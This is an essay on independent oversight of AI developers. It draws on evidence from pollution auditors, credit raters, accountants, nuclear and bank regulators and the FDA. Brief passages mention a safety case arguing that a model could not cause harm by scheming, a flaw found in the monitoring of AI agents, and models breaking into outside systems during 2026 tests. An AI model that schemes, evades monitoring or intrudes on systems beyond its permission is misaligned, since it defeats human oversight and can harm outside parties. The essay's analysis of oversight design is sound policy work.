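AI developers' published policies provide few of the protections that banks now have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve developers on 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% because of its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft, Cohere and Abu Dhabi-based G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. It was also often unclear who had the final say or a veto.

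| | Median developer | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Young companies have a good excuse for some low scores, since nobody yet knows how to measure many AI risks. That excuse is weakest for governance, because a developer can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit team without a scientific breakthrough. Governance also has the largest gap between the median score and what at least one developer has already promised.

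The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and they can go out of date. Anthropic, for example, scored poorly on having a board committee for AI risk but had one by October 2026. If the results from banks apply to AI companies, such a committee may be at least as valuable as a senior risk officer, particularly if its members understand the business and meet often.

Anthropic's officer would probably score high on a version of the bank index, because influential co-founders have held the post. But the index measures power, and a powerful officer may still want the company to continue. Ellul and Yerramilli left shares and options out when they measured the risk officer's pay, whereas a co-founder's fortune is mostly in shares. A junior employee with less to lose might judge a model more impartially but might also be easier to ignore.

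Soon after the release of GPT-5.6, the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported that OpenAI's safety department would answer to Mia Glaese, a vice-president whose job now covered both research and safety. It also reported that Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety work, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would take over on an interim basis. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said merging safety with research would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about developing, designing and launching models.

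OpenAI then reportedly broke up its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, though it denies this. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times and OpenAI agree that different senior people are responsible for different dangers, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says these people still form a preparedness team because they all report to Jain. In the account that OpenAI disputes, they work within other existing teams, and no single team has an overview of all the risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

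Whatever a risk team is called, it needs someone who can add up the risks and take the result to a person who is free to act on it. Jain seems to be in a position to add up the risks, but it is more doubtful that her superior, Glaese, is free to act on them, because Glaese is also responsible for research. This resembles the arrangement at Marshall, where safety staff worked under the people they were checking. Glaese may take safety very seriously, but she would have to weigh a halt against her own department's progress, and as the head of both groups she presumably influences pay and promotion in each.

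Chen's argument for the merger also has some merit. NASA's safety staff were so removed from the important decisions that nobody invited them to the call. People who work alongside researchers learn about problems sooner and can fix some of them before a halt becomes necessary. OpenAI still cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra under the new structure, two months after the reported break-up, although that halt may have cost the company little.

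A company could keep safety staff close to research while also letting them report directly to the board. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee receives regular reports, but if these come only from management, the committee may not hear about a disagreement that management has already settled. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive to tell the board about their joint decision, but directors could read it without learning that the officer had first argued for a halt. Both boards could address this by regularly meeting the head of safety alone and by requiring board approval before anyone dismisses that person or cuts their pay.

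*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a stronger check. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depended on it until they could. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything. This would reverse the burden of proof that defeated Thiokol's engineers, because staff would not have to prove that work was dangerous to stop it.

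No developer is known to have adopted these audits. They would test only whether people understand their work, so a team that understands a dangerous model could pass. Executives would also have to agree not to overrule the auditors, even just before an important launch.

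## Whether auditors report differently when the audited company pays them

Auditors who could stop a release, as Bodkin and colleagues propose, would still need someone to pay them. In most industries the audited company pays the auditor. It usually chooses the auditor too, so it can replace a strict one with a more lenient one. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, to test what happens when a company neither chooses nor pays its auditor.

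### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory chose and paid its own auditors, who visited three times a year for about a day each time. They measured the factory's pollution and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

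The rules included several safeguards. The regulator certified every audit team and had to recertify it every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificate, which would also void their reports for other plants.

The regulator's review of auditors was mostly a formality. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. Plants said they paid about 24,000 on average, but the researchers estimated that a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees (nearly $900). Many of the auditors with the best reputations had chosen to cut back or close their audit business and concentrate on consulting, because plants were paying for leniency and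 there was little demand for their audits.

### What happened under the new rules

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* compares with the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
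| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool |
| Re-checks | None | Engineering colleges re-measured 20% of readings without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Bonus from the second year |

The engineers re-checked an audit by measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant as the auditor had. In the final season, the researchers also had engineers re-measure a random sample of plants in the old system to see how inaccurate the auditors' reports there were.

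Duflo and colleagues reported in a 2012 draft that, under the old system, an audit was 29 percentage points more likely than a re-check of the same pollutant to show that the plant was within the limit. Auditors typically reported a figure just below the limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, and by the end of the experiment the average audit reading was statistically no lower than the average re-check.

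Some auditors worked under both systems, and these same people reported much more honestly for plants that hadn't hired them than for plants that had. This comes close to the ideal test of a structural incentive described earlier, and it makes it hard to blame the false reports on incompetence.

The plants responded by polluting less, and the fall in actual pollution was about as large as the change in what auditors reported. The fall came entirely from the plants with the worst water pollution, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely. Auditors were most likely to lie about the pollutants that most often led to a penalty, and this remained partly true under the new system.

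If AI evaluators behave similarly, their results should tend to fall just short of the capability levels at which a developer's framework requires new safeguards. Researchers could look for this pattern once enough results are public. A cluster just below a threshold would be a good reason to repeat the tests, though it would not prove dishonesty, since a developer might stop a training run at that point on purpose.

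In January 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and re-checks of their audits, according to 3ie, a funder of the study. It also began to set the auditors' fee in advance.

### Which change made the auditors honest

We can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from ending payment by the plant, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and re-checks all started together, for the same plants. The fee also rose to nearly twice what plants usually said they paid, so an auditor could afford to do the work properly. Only the accuracy bonus came later. Duflo and colleagues conclude from the timing that it improved reporting further, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so this evidence doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

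In an invented example, an honest report would cost an auditor 10,000 rupees in future business, and losing the certificate would cost 200,000. The regulator catches 1% of false reports without re-checks and 20% with them. Re-checks therefore raise the expected loss from lying from 2,000 rupees to 40,000, which is enough to make an auditor interested only in money report honestly.

| | Plant chooses and pays | Regulator assigns and pays |
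|---|---|---|
| No re-checks | Gain 10,000, expected loss 2,000: lies | Gain 0, expected loss 2,000: tells the truth |
| Re-checks | Gain 10,000, expected loss 40,000: tells the truth | Gain 0, expected loss 40,000: tells the truth |

The Gujarat experiment introduced both reforms together, moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right, so it could not show whether either would have worked alone. Either would have been enough in the example, but in practice a plant might still bribe an auditor it had not chosen, and an auditor would have no reason to fear a re-check if they expected the regulator to ignore a failed one.

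The difference matters for AI companies because they might accept re-checks much more readily than an auditor chosen by someone else. The Gujarat results are good evidence that the whole package works, but they don't show whether any one part would work alone. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, did tell Quartz in *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited* that firms should not hire their own auditors if this can be avoided. He thought the advice less relevant to the United States, where automatic equipment often measures emissions.

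### When borrowers began to pay for credit ratings

Credit ratings better isolate the effect of payment. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors used to pay the agencies for these ratings. Moody's started charging borrowers instead in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging borrowers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy would not explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds at the same time.

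The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved a borrower about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had just become more optimistic, we would expect its ratings of other bonds to have risen too.

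Higher ratings can still be accurate, because an agency that works for the borrower may learn things that outsiders don't know. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches in the early 1970s and found that agencies paid by borrowers became better at predicting defaults, compared with those paid by investors, and gave earlier warning of them. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. Bonsall therefore argues that the increase in ratings found by Jiang and colleagues reflects better information.

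Both explanations can be partly true. An agency might learn more from a borrower and still give it the benefit of the doubt when the fee is large. AI evaluators face the same trade-off, since a developer is more likely to show its confidential research to an evaluator under contract than to a hostile critic. An evaluator with no ties to any developer may be impartial but know little about the model it is judging.

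*Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, found that Moody's ratings became more favourable to borrowers than S&P's after Moody's shares began trading publicly in 2000, especially for clients with whom it had a greater conflict of interest. Better information seems a weaker explanation here, because there was little sign that the higher ratings predicted defaults any better. Moody's had charged borrowers for 30 years by then, so the form of payment had not changed. The need to please shareholders may have made the existing conflict of interest worse, and the same could happen if AI evaluators grow into large commercial firms.

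Secrecy may also make ratings worse. Some borrowers obtain private ratings, which the public does not see. Columbia Business School's *Inflated private ratings are masking credit risk, Columbia study says* reports that these are more inflated and less accurate than public ratings. Borrowers who choose private ratings may differ from those who don't, but outsiders also can't find mistakes in a rating that is never published. Many contracts between AI developers and evaluators have terms that the public rarely sees.

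Auditors are not necessarily neutral when someone other than the audited company pays them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found in an experiment that raters paid by investors tended to favour their clients' financial positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. An AI auditor paid by an insurer might similarly lean towards caution, and one paid by a government that wanted its national industry to win might lean towards leniency. Gujarat's common pool avoided most of this problem by paying auditors the same amount whatever they found.

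### Analysts who want a job with the company they rate

Changing who pays the firm does not change an individual auditor's career ambitions. Credit analysts regularly go to work for companies they have rated, and people often call this movement of staff between an oversight body and the companies it oversees the "revolving door".

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined credit analysts who later went to work for companies they had rated, and compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings. They did not inflate the ratings of other companies, so general optimism does not explain the difference. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the companies' credit quality.

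However, the hope of a better job can make analysts work harder. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts who rated more than 24,000 complex securities issued between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities rated by Moody's. The banks preferred accurate analysts. An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above the average for similar work was 78% more likely to be hired, an increase of 5.5 percentage points.

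This might only mean that good analysts get good jobs. Kempf therefore looked at periods when the banks suddenly wanted to hire more or fewer people, and at analysts whose colleagues had recently left for a bank. In both tests, a one standard deviation increase in the chance of being hired improved an analyst's accuracy by around 40%. Kempf measured accuracy using later corrections made by a separate team at Moody's, so analysts could not improve their scores by refusing to admit mistakes.

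Yet Kempf also found favouritism. Optimism about a bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire the analyst, although general optimism did not improve an analyst's job prospects. She suggests that banning analysts only from joining companies they have recently rated would do less damage than a broader ban, because they could still hope to impress other employers.

A narrow ban would be harder to design for AI. An investment analyst has many possible employers, but only a few companies train frontier models, and an experienced evaluator may have tested models from all of them. Barring evaluators from joining any company whose models they had recently tested could therefore rule out nearly the whole industry. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend seem a reasonable compromise because they only delay these moves, but a few months would probably not deter someone planning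 a career.

### Auditors who warn that a client may fail

The strongest evidence against a simple link between fees and leniency comes from accounting. An auditor that seriously doubts a client can stay in business should say so in a going-concern opinion. This is one of the most damaging things an auditor can write about a client, because it can frighten lenders, suppliers and investors. It does not close the company, but it is closer to a halt than a minor objection to the accounts would be.

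In the late 1990s, critics worried that audit firms earned too much from selling consulting and other services to the companies they audited. If this income made auditors lenient, companies that bought more of these services should have received fewer warnings. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between fees for these services and warnings. It also found none for audit fees or total fees, and the results held under several other methods.

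*Does size matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined whether auditors were more lenient with their biggest clients. It measured a client's size relative to the local office that ran the audit, because a client can be minor to a global firm but essential to one of its offices. The five largest audit firms did not report more favourably on larger clients, and Francis (2000) wrote in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that auditors were "tougher" on them. Larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning and had less freedom over accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on accounting judgement rather than cash.

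*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found that financially stressed manufacturers paying higher audit fees received more warnings, and that fees for other services made no difference. But high audit fees may reflect risk as well as encourage leniency. An auditor has to do more work on a company in trouble and may charge it more, so some of the companies paying the highest fees are also the most likely to deserve a warning. Researchers adjust for financial distress, but they can't measure everything the auditor knows.

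Later results are more mixed. *Reexamining the influence of large clients on office-level auditor reporting decisions* (Lim, 2016) repeated the test with newer data and actual fees instead of the original's estimates. Auditors no longer gave higher-paying clients more warnings, and they allowed those clients more freedom over accruals. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found fewer warnings where auditors earned more from other services. The auditors could have been lenient, or the extra work could have taught them enough about a client to avoid a false alarm.

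How a firm pays its partners might matter more than the total fee. Some firms pay partners mainly from the profits of their own office, so those partners lose more income when a local client leaves, while other firms share profits worldwide. *Going-Concern Opinions* (2000) describes an earlier experiment in which partners paid from local profits were less likely to insist on corrections that reduced a client's income. The study itself examined real audits and found no direct effect of the pay plan on going-concern warnings, although the effect seemed to depend on the client's size.

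These studies can't rule out a moderate effect. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that going-concern warnings and accruals may be too crude to reveal one. A warning is a yes-or-no decision, and many companies are so healthy or so close to bankruptcy that no auditor would hesitate. An auditor could be slightly lenient in every doubtful case without much changing the total number of warnings. Still, if paying clients could usually get auditors to keep quiet about problems, as Gujarat's plants seemed to, these studies should have detected it.

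### What auditors have to lose

Accountants and Gujarat's pollution auditors both depended on clients for their income, but the accountants had much more to fear from a false report. Nobody normally checked whether the pollution auditors' readings were accurate, whereas a company's bankruptcy is public and investors can read the auditor's last opinion. They may sue the auditor for their losses, and other clients may leave because people no longer trust the auditor's reports. DeFond and colleagues suggest that these fears outweigh the benefits of pleasing a client.

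Suppose a client brings an audit firm $1 million a year in profit and has a 5% chance of failing soon. If it fails after the auditor gave no warning, lawsuits and lost business will cost the firm $40 million. Staying silent therefore costs $2 million on average, twice the client's annual profit to the firm. But if there is only a one in ten chance that anyone connects a failure with the auditor, the expected cost falls to $200,000 and staying silent becomes profitable.

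A bigger client can give an auditor more reason both to be lenient and to be strict, since it pays more but its failure hurts more investors. Reynolds and Francis think the risk of lawsuits explains why auditors were stricter with large clients. But an audit firm can be sued for failing to give a warning, while an unnecessary warning may only annoy a client, so a strong fear of lawsuits could lead to too many warnings. Among AI auditors, the same fear could lead to wrongful halts.

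For now, an AI evaluator is closer to Gujarat's auditors than to a large accounting firm. Serious harm from a model may take years to appear, and even then outsiders may not know whether an evaluator missed something or never had access to it. A small nonprofit evaluator would have little money for victims to claim. A big accounting firm has thousands of clients, but an AI evaluator has few potential ones, so it might lose a large share of its work by offending one developer. Reputation is the best counterweight available, and it gives evaluators a real reason to report honestly, because a developer would gain little from approval that nobody trusted.

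Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though it risked ruin by doing so. In 2002, after that scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a nonprofit corporation to inspect and fine the auditors of American public companies. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change their audit firm regularly, but Congress did not require it. Congress thus added something like Gujarat's re-checks but left companies to hire and pay their auditors.

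### Who chooses, pays and admits AI evaluators

Gujarat's plants had to let their auditors in, but an AI developer can usually decide whether an outsider sees anything beyond its public products. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments still rely on public information. When developers give evaluators confidential access, they normally negotiate a separate contract for each project. A developer can therefore influence an assessment's result even if it doesn't pay the evaluator.

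Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that its auditors check whether a company has suitable management processes, not whether staff understand the systems they are building. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness. It does not require developers to show evaluators their development process or underlying code, or to let them question the people who built a model.

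None of this resembles Gujarat's new system very closely. The nearest equivalents are recommendations by Brundage and colleagues.

| Gujarat's new rule | Nearest equivalent proposed for AI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor |
| Fixed fee from a common pool | A search for ways to pay that make auditors less dependent on developers |
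| Unannounced re-checks | Independent analysis of audit quality, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation |
| Pay for accuracy | None |

Standard terms would prevent a developer from demanding a softer test, but the developer could still choose the evaluator it expected to be most lenient. A common pool would be fairly easy to set up. Each developer could pay a levy based on its computing budget, and an independent body could spend the money on audits. Random assignment is harder when only a handful of groups are qualified to test a frontier model and some of them have former colleagues at the company being tested.

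Re-checks would work well for the measurements in an AI audit but badly for the judgements. A second evaluator can run the same test on the same version of a model and compare the scores, much as Gujarat's engineers took a second water sample. But no measurement can establish whether a safety case is convincing. Two honest experts may disagree about it, and paying for accuracy would then mean rewarding whoever agreed with the checker. Developers and auditors could still re-check the measurements, which would leave less room for bias in the judgement that follows.

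### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, shows what reviewers can do without special access. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, because the model would need both to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation well enough. According to Google DeepMind's tests, the model did not have both abilities.

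The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. They worked from published documents, and their only contact with Google DeepMind was when it clarified its main claim before they started and commented on a draft near the end. The company could not have prevented the review by refusing access, because it had already published the safety case. The reviewers praised it for publishing.

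The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The safety case covered internal deployment but did not specify which teams would use the model, or whether internal deployment meant DeepMind alone or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on the model's release.

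They also doubted that a model would need much stealth to do great damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in August 2012 when faulty software it had installed sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change that nobody was trying to hide. A model with similar access might not need to hide its actions either.

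The reviewers could criticise the argument freely, but they could not look for evidence that Google DeepMind had left out. They were like an auditor in Gujarat who reads a plant's report carefully but takes no water sample, and so can find a missing definition but not a false measurement. The review also appeared after Google had released the model, so it could improve the next safety case but not delay that release.

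METR has worked more closely with Anthropic in reviewing the company's risk reports. Closer contact lets an evaluator check more, but it also gives the company more opportunity to influence the evaluator, as Bonsall's and Jiang's different readings of the same credit ratings suggest. In the best arrangement, the auditor would have deep access, and someone outside the developer's control would choose and pay the auditor. No published review of a frontier model is known to have met all three conditions.

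### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company instead of testing a finished model from a distance. Yeni Şafak reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic repeated its commitment in its prospectus in October.

Embedding evaluators inside the developer could solve the problem of access. An embedded evaluator can see a worrying result before anyone has written it up, and may notice which tests the developer chose not to run. Embedding would also cover internal deployment, which a test just before public release would catch too late. In their pilot review of OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in the monitoring of AI agents that outsiders could hardly have discovered from the company's public statements.

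But lack of access wasn't the main problem in Gujarat, where auditors stood inside the plant with their own instruments and still reported false figures. If a developer chooses and pays its embedded evaluators and can decline to renew their contracts, it has recreated Gujarat's old system with better access. Working beside the same people for months could also make evaluators more sympathetic to them, which might begin the moral seduction described earlier.

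The pilot also lacked a re-check, because METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs. A simple improvement would be for a different group to run unannounced tests on a random sample of the evaluators' findings and the company's repairs. The evaluators would then know that someone might discover what they had missed.

Bodkin and colleagues would give embedded auditors more power than this, by letting them choose which research to examine and stop work that failed, although staff could appeal. Letting auditors choose helps prevent a developer from steering them towards its tidiest project. But a company also gains more from a lenient auditor when auditors can stop its work, just as Gujarat's auditors lied most about the pollutants that led to penalties. Who appoints the auditors therefore matters more when they have stronger powers.

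### Laws on AI auditors and the White House Accord

Some American proposals would give private auditors a legal role. Bodkin and colleagues describe a plan for governments to license private organisations to verify that AI developers follow the rules. Under a 2025 version of a Californian bill, SB 813, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage.

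A licence gives an auditor something to lose, but Gujarat's auditors already had certificates to lose under the old system, and these did little to keep them honest while the regulator seldom checked their work. If a state approved several certifiers and let developers choose among them, the certifiers could compete for business by being lenient. Legal protection for certified developers would strengthen that incentive, since a certificate would be valuable to a developer even if customers ignored it. It would also reduce developers' fear of lawsuits, which otherwise gives them a reason to want an honest audit.

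A 2025 version of another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have let members of the public report auditors' misconduct. Such reports might expose a flagrantly dishonest auditor. They are a much weaker check than Gujarat's re-measurements, because somebody has to notice the misconduct, and the people best placed to notice often work for the auditor or the developer.

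The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, calls for outside auditors as well as internal controls. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A signatory could therefore ignore even an independent auditor's conclusions without breaking the law. In Gujarat, honest audits led plants to cut pollution because they feared the regulator, and only the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear it, made cuts.

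## Whether public oversight bodies act too late or too readily

Gujarat's worst polluters feared their regulator, but regulators don't always act when they learn of a problem. Critics fault nuclear and bank supervisors for letting dangerous operations continue for too long, and drug regulators for keeping useful products from the public. Both complaints can be fair, because a nuclear or bank supervisor usually has to stop something already running, whereas a drug regulator mostly decides whether something new may begin.

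### The Davis-Besse reactor

In spring 2001, a South Carolina nuclear plant found large cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor. That August, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of the twelve reactors most at risk to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, would have had to shut its reactor down for the inspection. It wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down for refuelling anyway.

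On 21 November, NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant by the end of the year. Eight days later, the official in charge of reactor regulation concluded that the plant could safely run until 16 February if FirstEnergy took extra precautions. After the shutdown, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's steel lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through to a thin inner lining, which was bulging and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

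The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the delay was due "in large part" to a wish to spare FirstEnergy money. He also found that the agency seemed to require "absolute proof" of a danger before shutting a plant. When asked why 31 December mattered more for safety than, say, 1 January, staff had no good answer. The same objection applies to almost any deadline, so a regulator that accepts it can always justify waiting a little longer.

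The commission's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected most of this on behalf of all the commissioners. He replied that the agency's experts had all agreed that the cracks posed no significant safety concern during a short delay, and that the inspection later confirmed their predictions about the cracks. Nobody at the agency had known about the hole. He conceded only that staff should have documented their decision sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's precautions.

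Meserve was right that the hole doesn't prove the decision about the cracks was wrong, but GAO found faults that don't depend on hindsight. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so staff used its guidance on licence changes. They estimated a risk higher than the agency generally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought even that estimate was too low. Staff had first decided the plant failed several safety tests, and they never clearly explained whether it later passed them. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report lacked balance, and it refused to write specific guidance on shutdowns because it thought its existing guidance was enough.

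Poor information is a rival explanation for the delay. FirstEnergy had sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough, and it later paid $28 million for hiding the damage, as EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reported. The NRC's own inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid without realising what they meant, so even a regulator eager to halt the plant might have missed the hole. The two explanations are connected, because a regulator that must prove a plant is dangerous needs evidence from the owner, who has a reason to withhold it.

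By 2004 the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history. The order came in 1987, after the agency found control-room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. This count understates the NRC's influence, since owners often shut plants down before the agency orders them to, as FirstEnergy eventually did. Still, the NRC seems to have used its strongest power only when the danger was obvious.

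### Why bank supervisors wait

Forbearance is a banking supervisor's choice to let a troubled bank stay open when the rules would allow or require closing it. Supervisors can also be slow at an earlier stage, when a bank could still fix its problems. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. A review led by Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found the following month that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had noticed many of its weaknesses but kept gathering evidence instead of forcing it to act.

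Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof, although no written policy required this. The NRC's inspector general had described a similarly informal standard two decades earlier. Barr had some reason to favour this explanation because it put part of the blame on his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who disputed it.

Supervisors may also delay to protect their reputations. In *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor model a supervisor who monitors how much risk a bank takes and later decides whether to close it. The public can't observe how good the supervisor is at monitoring, but a closure suggests the supervisor missed something. A supervisor who cares about looking competent therefore closes weak banks later than society would want. Banks expect this leniency and take more risks from the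 start.

An AI office could face the same temptation after testing a model and finding nothing alarming. If the model later proved dangerous, calling for its withdrawal would draw attention to the earlier test.

Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, argue that such delays can serve the public. In their model, closing one bank leads depositors to doubt the supervisor's judgement, so they withdraw money from other banks that the same supervisor approved. A supervisor can prevent this panic by secretly keeping the weak bank open, but this is worthwhile only if the supervisor has a middling reputation. A supervisor with an excellent reputation can close a bank without causing a panic, and one with a terrible reputation has approved so many bad banks that they aren't worth saving. As an example, they note that customers rushed to withdraw money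 from the British bank Northern Rock after the Bank of England announced emergency funding for it, while HBOS and RBS received secret support and suffered no such run.

This defence of secrecy is much weaker for AI. A sound bank can fail if depositors lose faith in its supervisor and withdraw their money, but a safe AI model doesn't become dangerous because people lose faith in the office that tested it. Morrison and White themselves recommend forcing a supervisor with a weak reputation to be open about its decisions. That seems a sensible rule for AI offices too, since most are only a few years old.

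Elections affect when governments act on failing banks. *The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years, and governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or revoke its licence before an election than after one. *Elections, political competition and bank failure* (Liu and Ngo, 2013) found that US banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for state governor. The effect was twice as large where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the state legislature.

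Elections for governor follow a fixed calendar, so the banks' own condition probably doesn't explain the American pattern. The Russian evidence is less clear. *The politics of bank failures in Russia* (Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues, 2022) also found fewer failures in the twelve months before presidential elections. But the drop was no larger for banks whose failure would have been more politically damaging, although we would expect a larger drop for those banks if politicians had been protecting them.

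A supervisor may also delay closing a bank for a more innocent reason. Kenneth Kasa and Mark Spiegel argue that supervisors can sensibly judge banks against one another, because a recession hurts good and bad managers alike. A supervisor who does this will close fewer banks in bad times, even without political pressure. Data on American banks from 1992 to 1997 fitted this account, since a bank's chance of closure depended on the average condition of other banks as well as its own.

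Judging AI developers against one another would be risky. In 2026, several leading developers' models broke into outside systems during tests, and an official who compared the companies might conclude that none was unusually careless. A problem shared by several banks may be bad luck that will pass, but a safety problem shared by all the leading AI developers puts the public in more danger.

### Whether drug regulators are too cautious

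The Friedmans thought drug officials were too cautious because the public notices a harmful drug more easily than the absence of a good one. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) tested a version of this claim in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* Clinical trials are conventionally designed so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. A lower limit would keep out more ineffective drugs but also reject more good ones. For each of 25 deadly diseases, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the limit that would minimise the expected harm to patients from both kinds of mistake.

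For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the best limit was roughly 24% to 28%, so the usual standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer it was between 1% and 2%, so the standard was slightly too lax. This pattern looks more like the selfish reviewer in the threshold model, who applies the same threshold whatever society stands to gain or lose, than like officials who are simply afraid of approving bad drugs. In practice, the FDA is more flexible than this and often accepts weaker evidence for drugs against deadly diseases.

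A deadline can make even a cautious agency hasty. Under a 1992 law, the FDA began collecting fees from drug companies and agreed to review most applications within a fixed time. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that approvals bunched in the two months before the deadline, and reported that these drugs had more safety problems later. In the original article, the odds of a company withdrawing such a drug for safety reasons were more than five times as high as for other drugs, though the margin of error was very wide.

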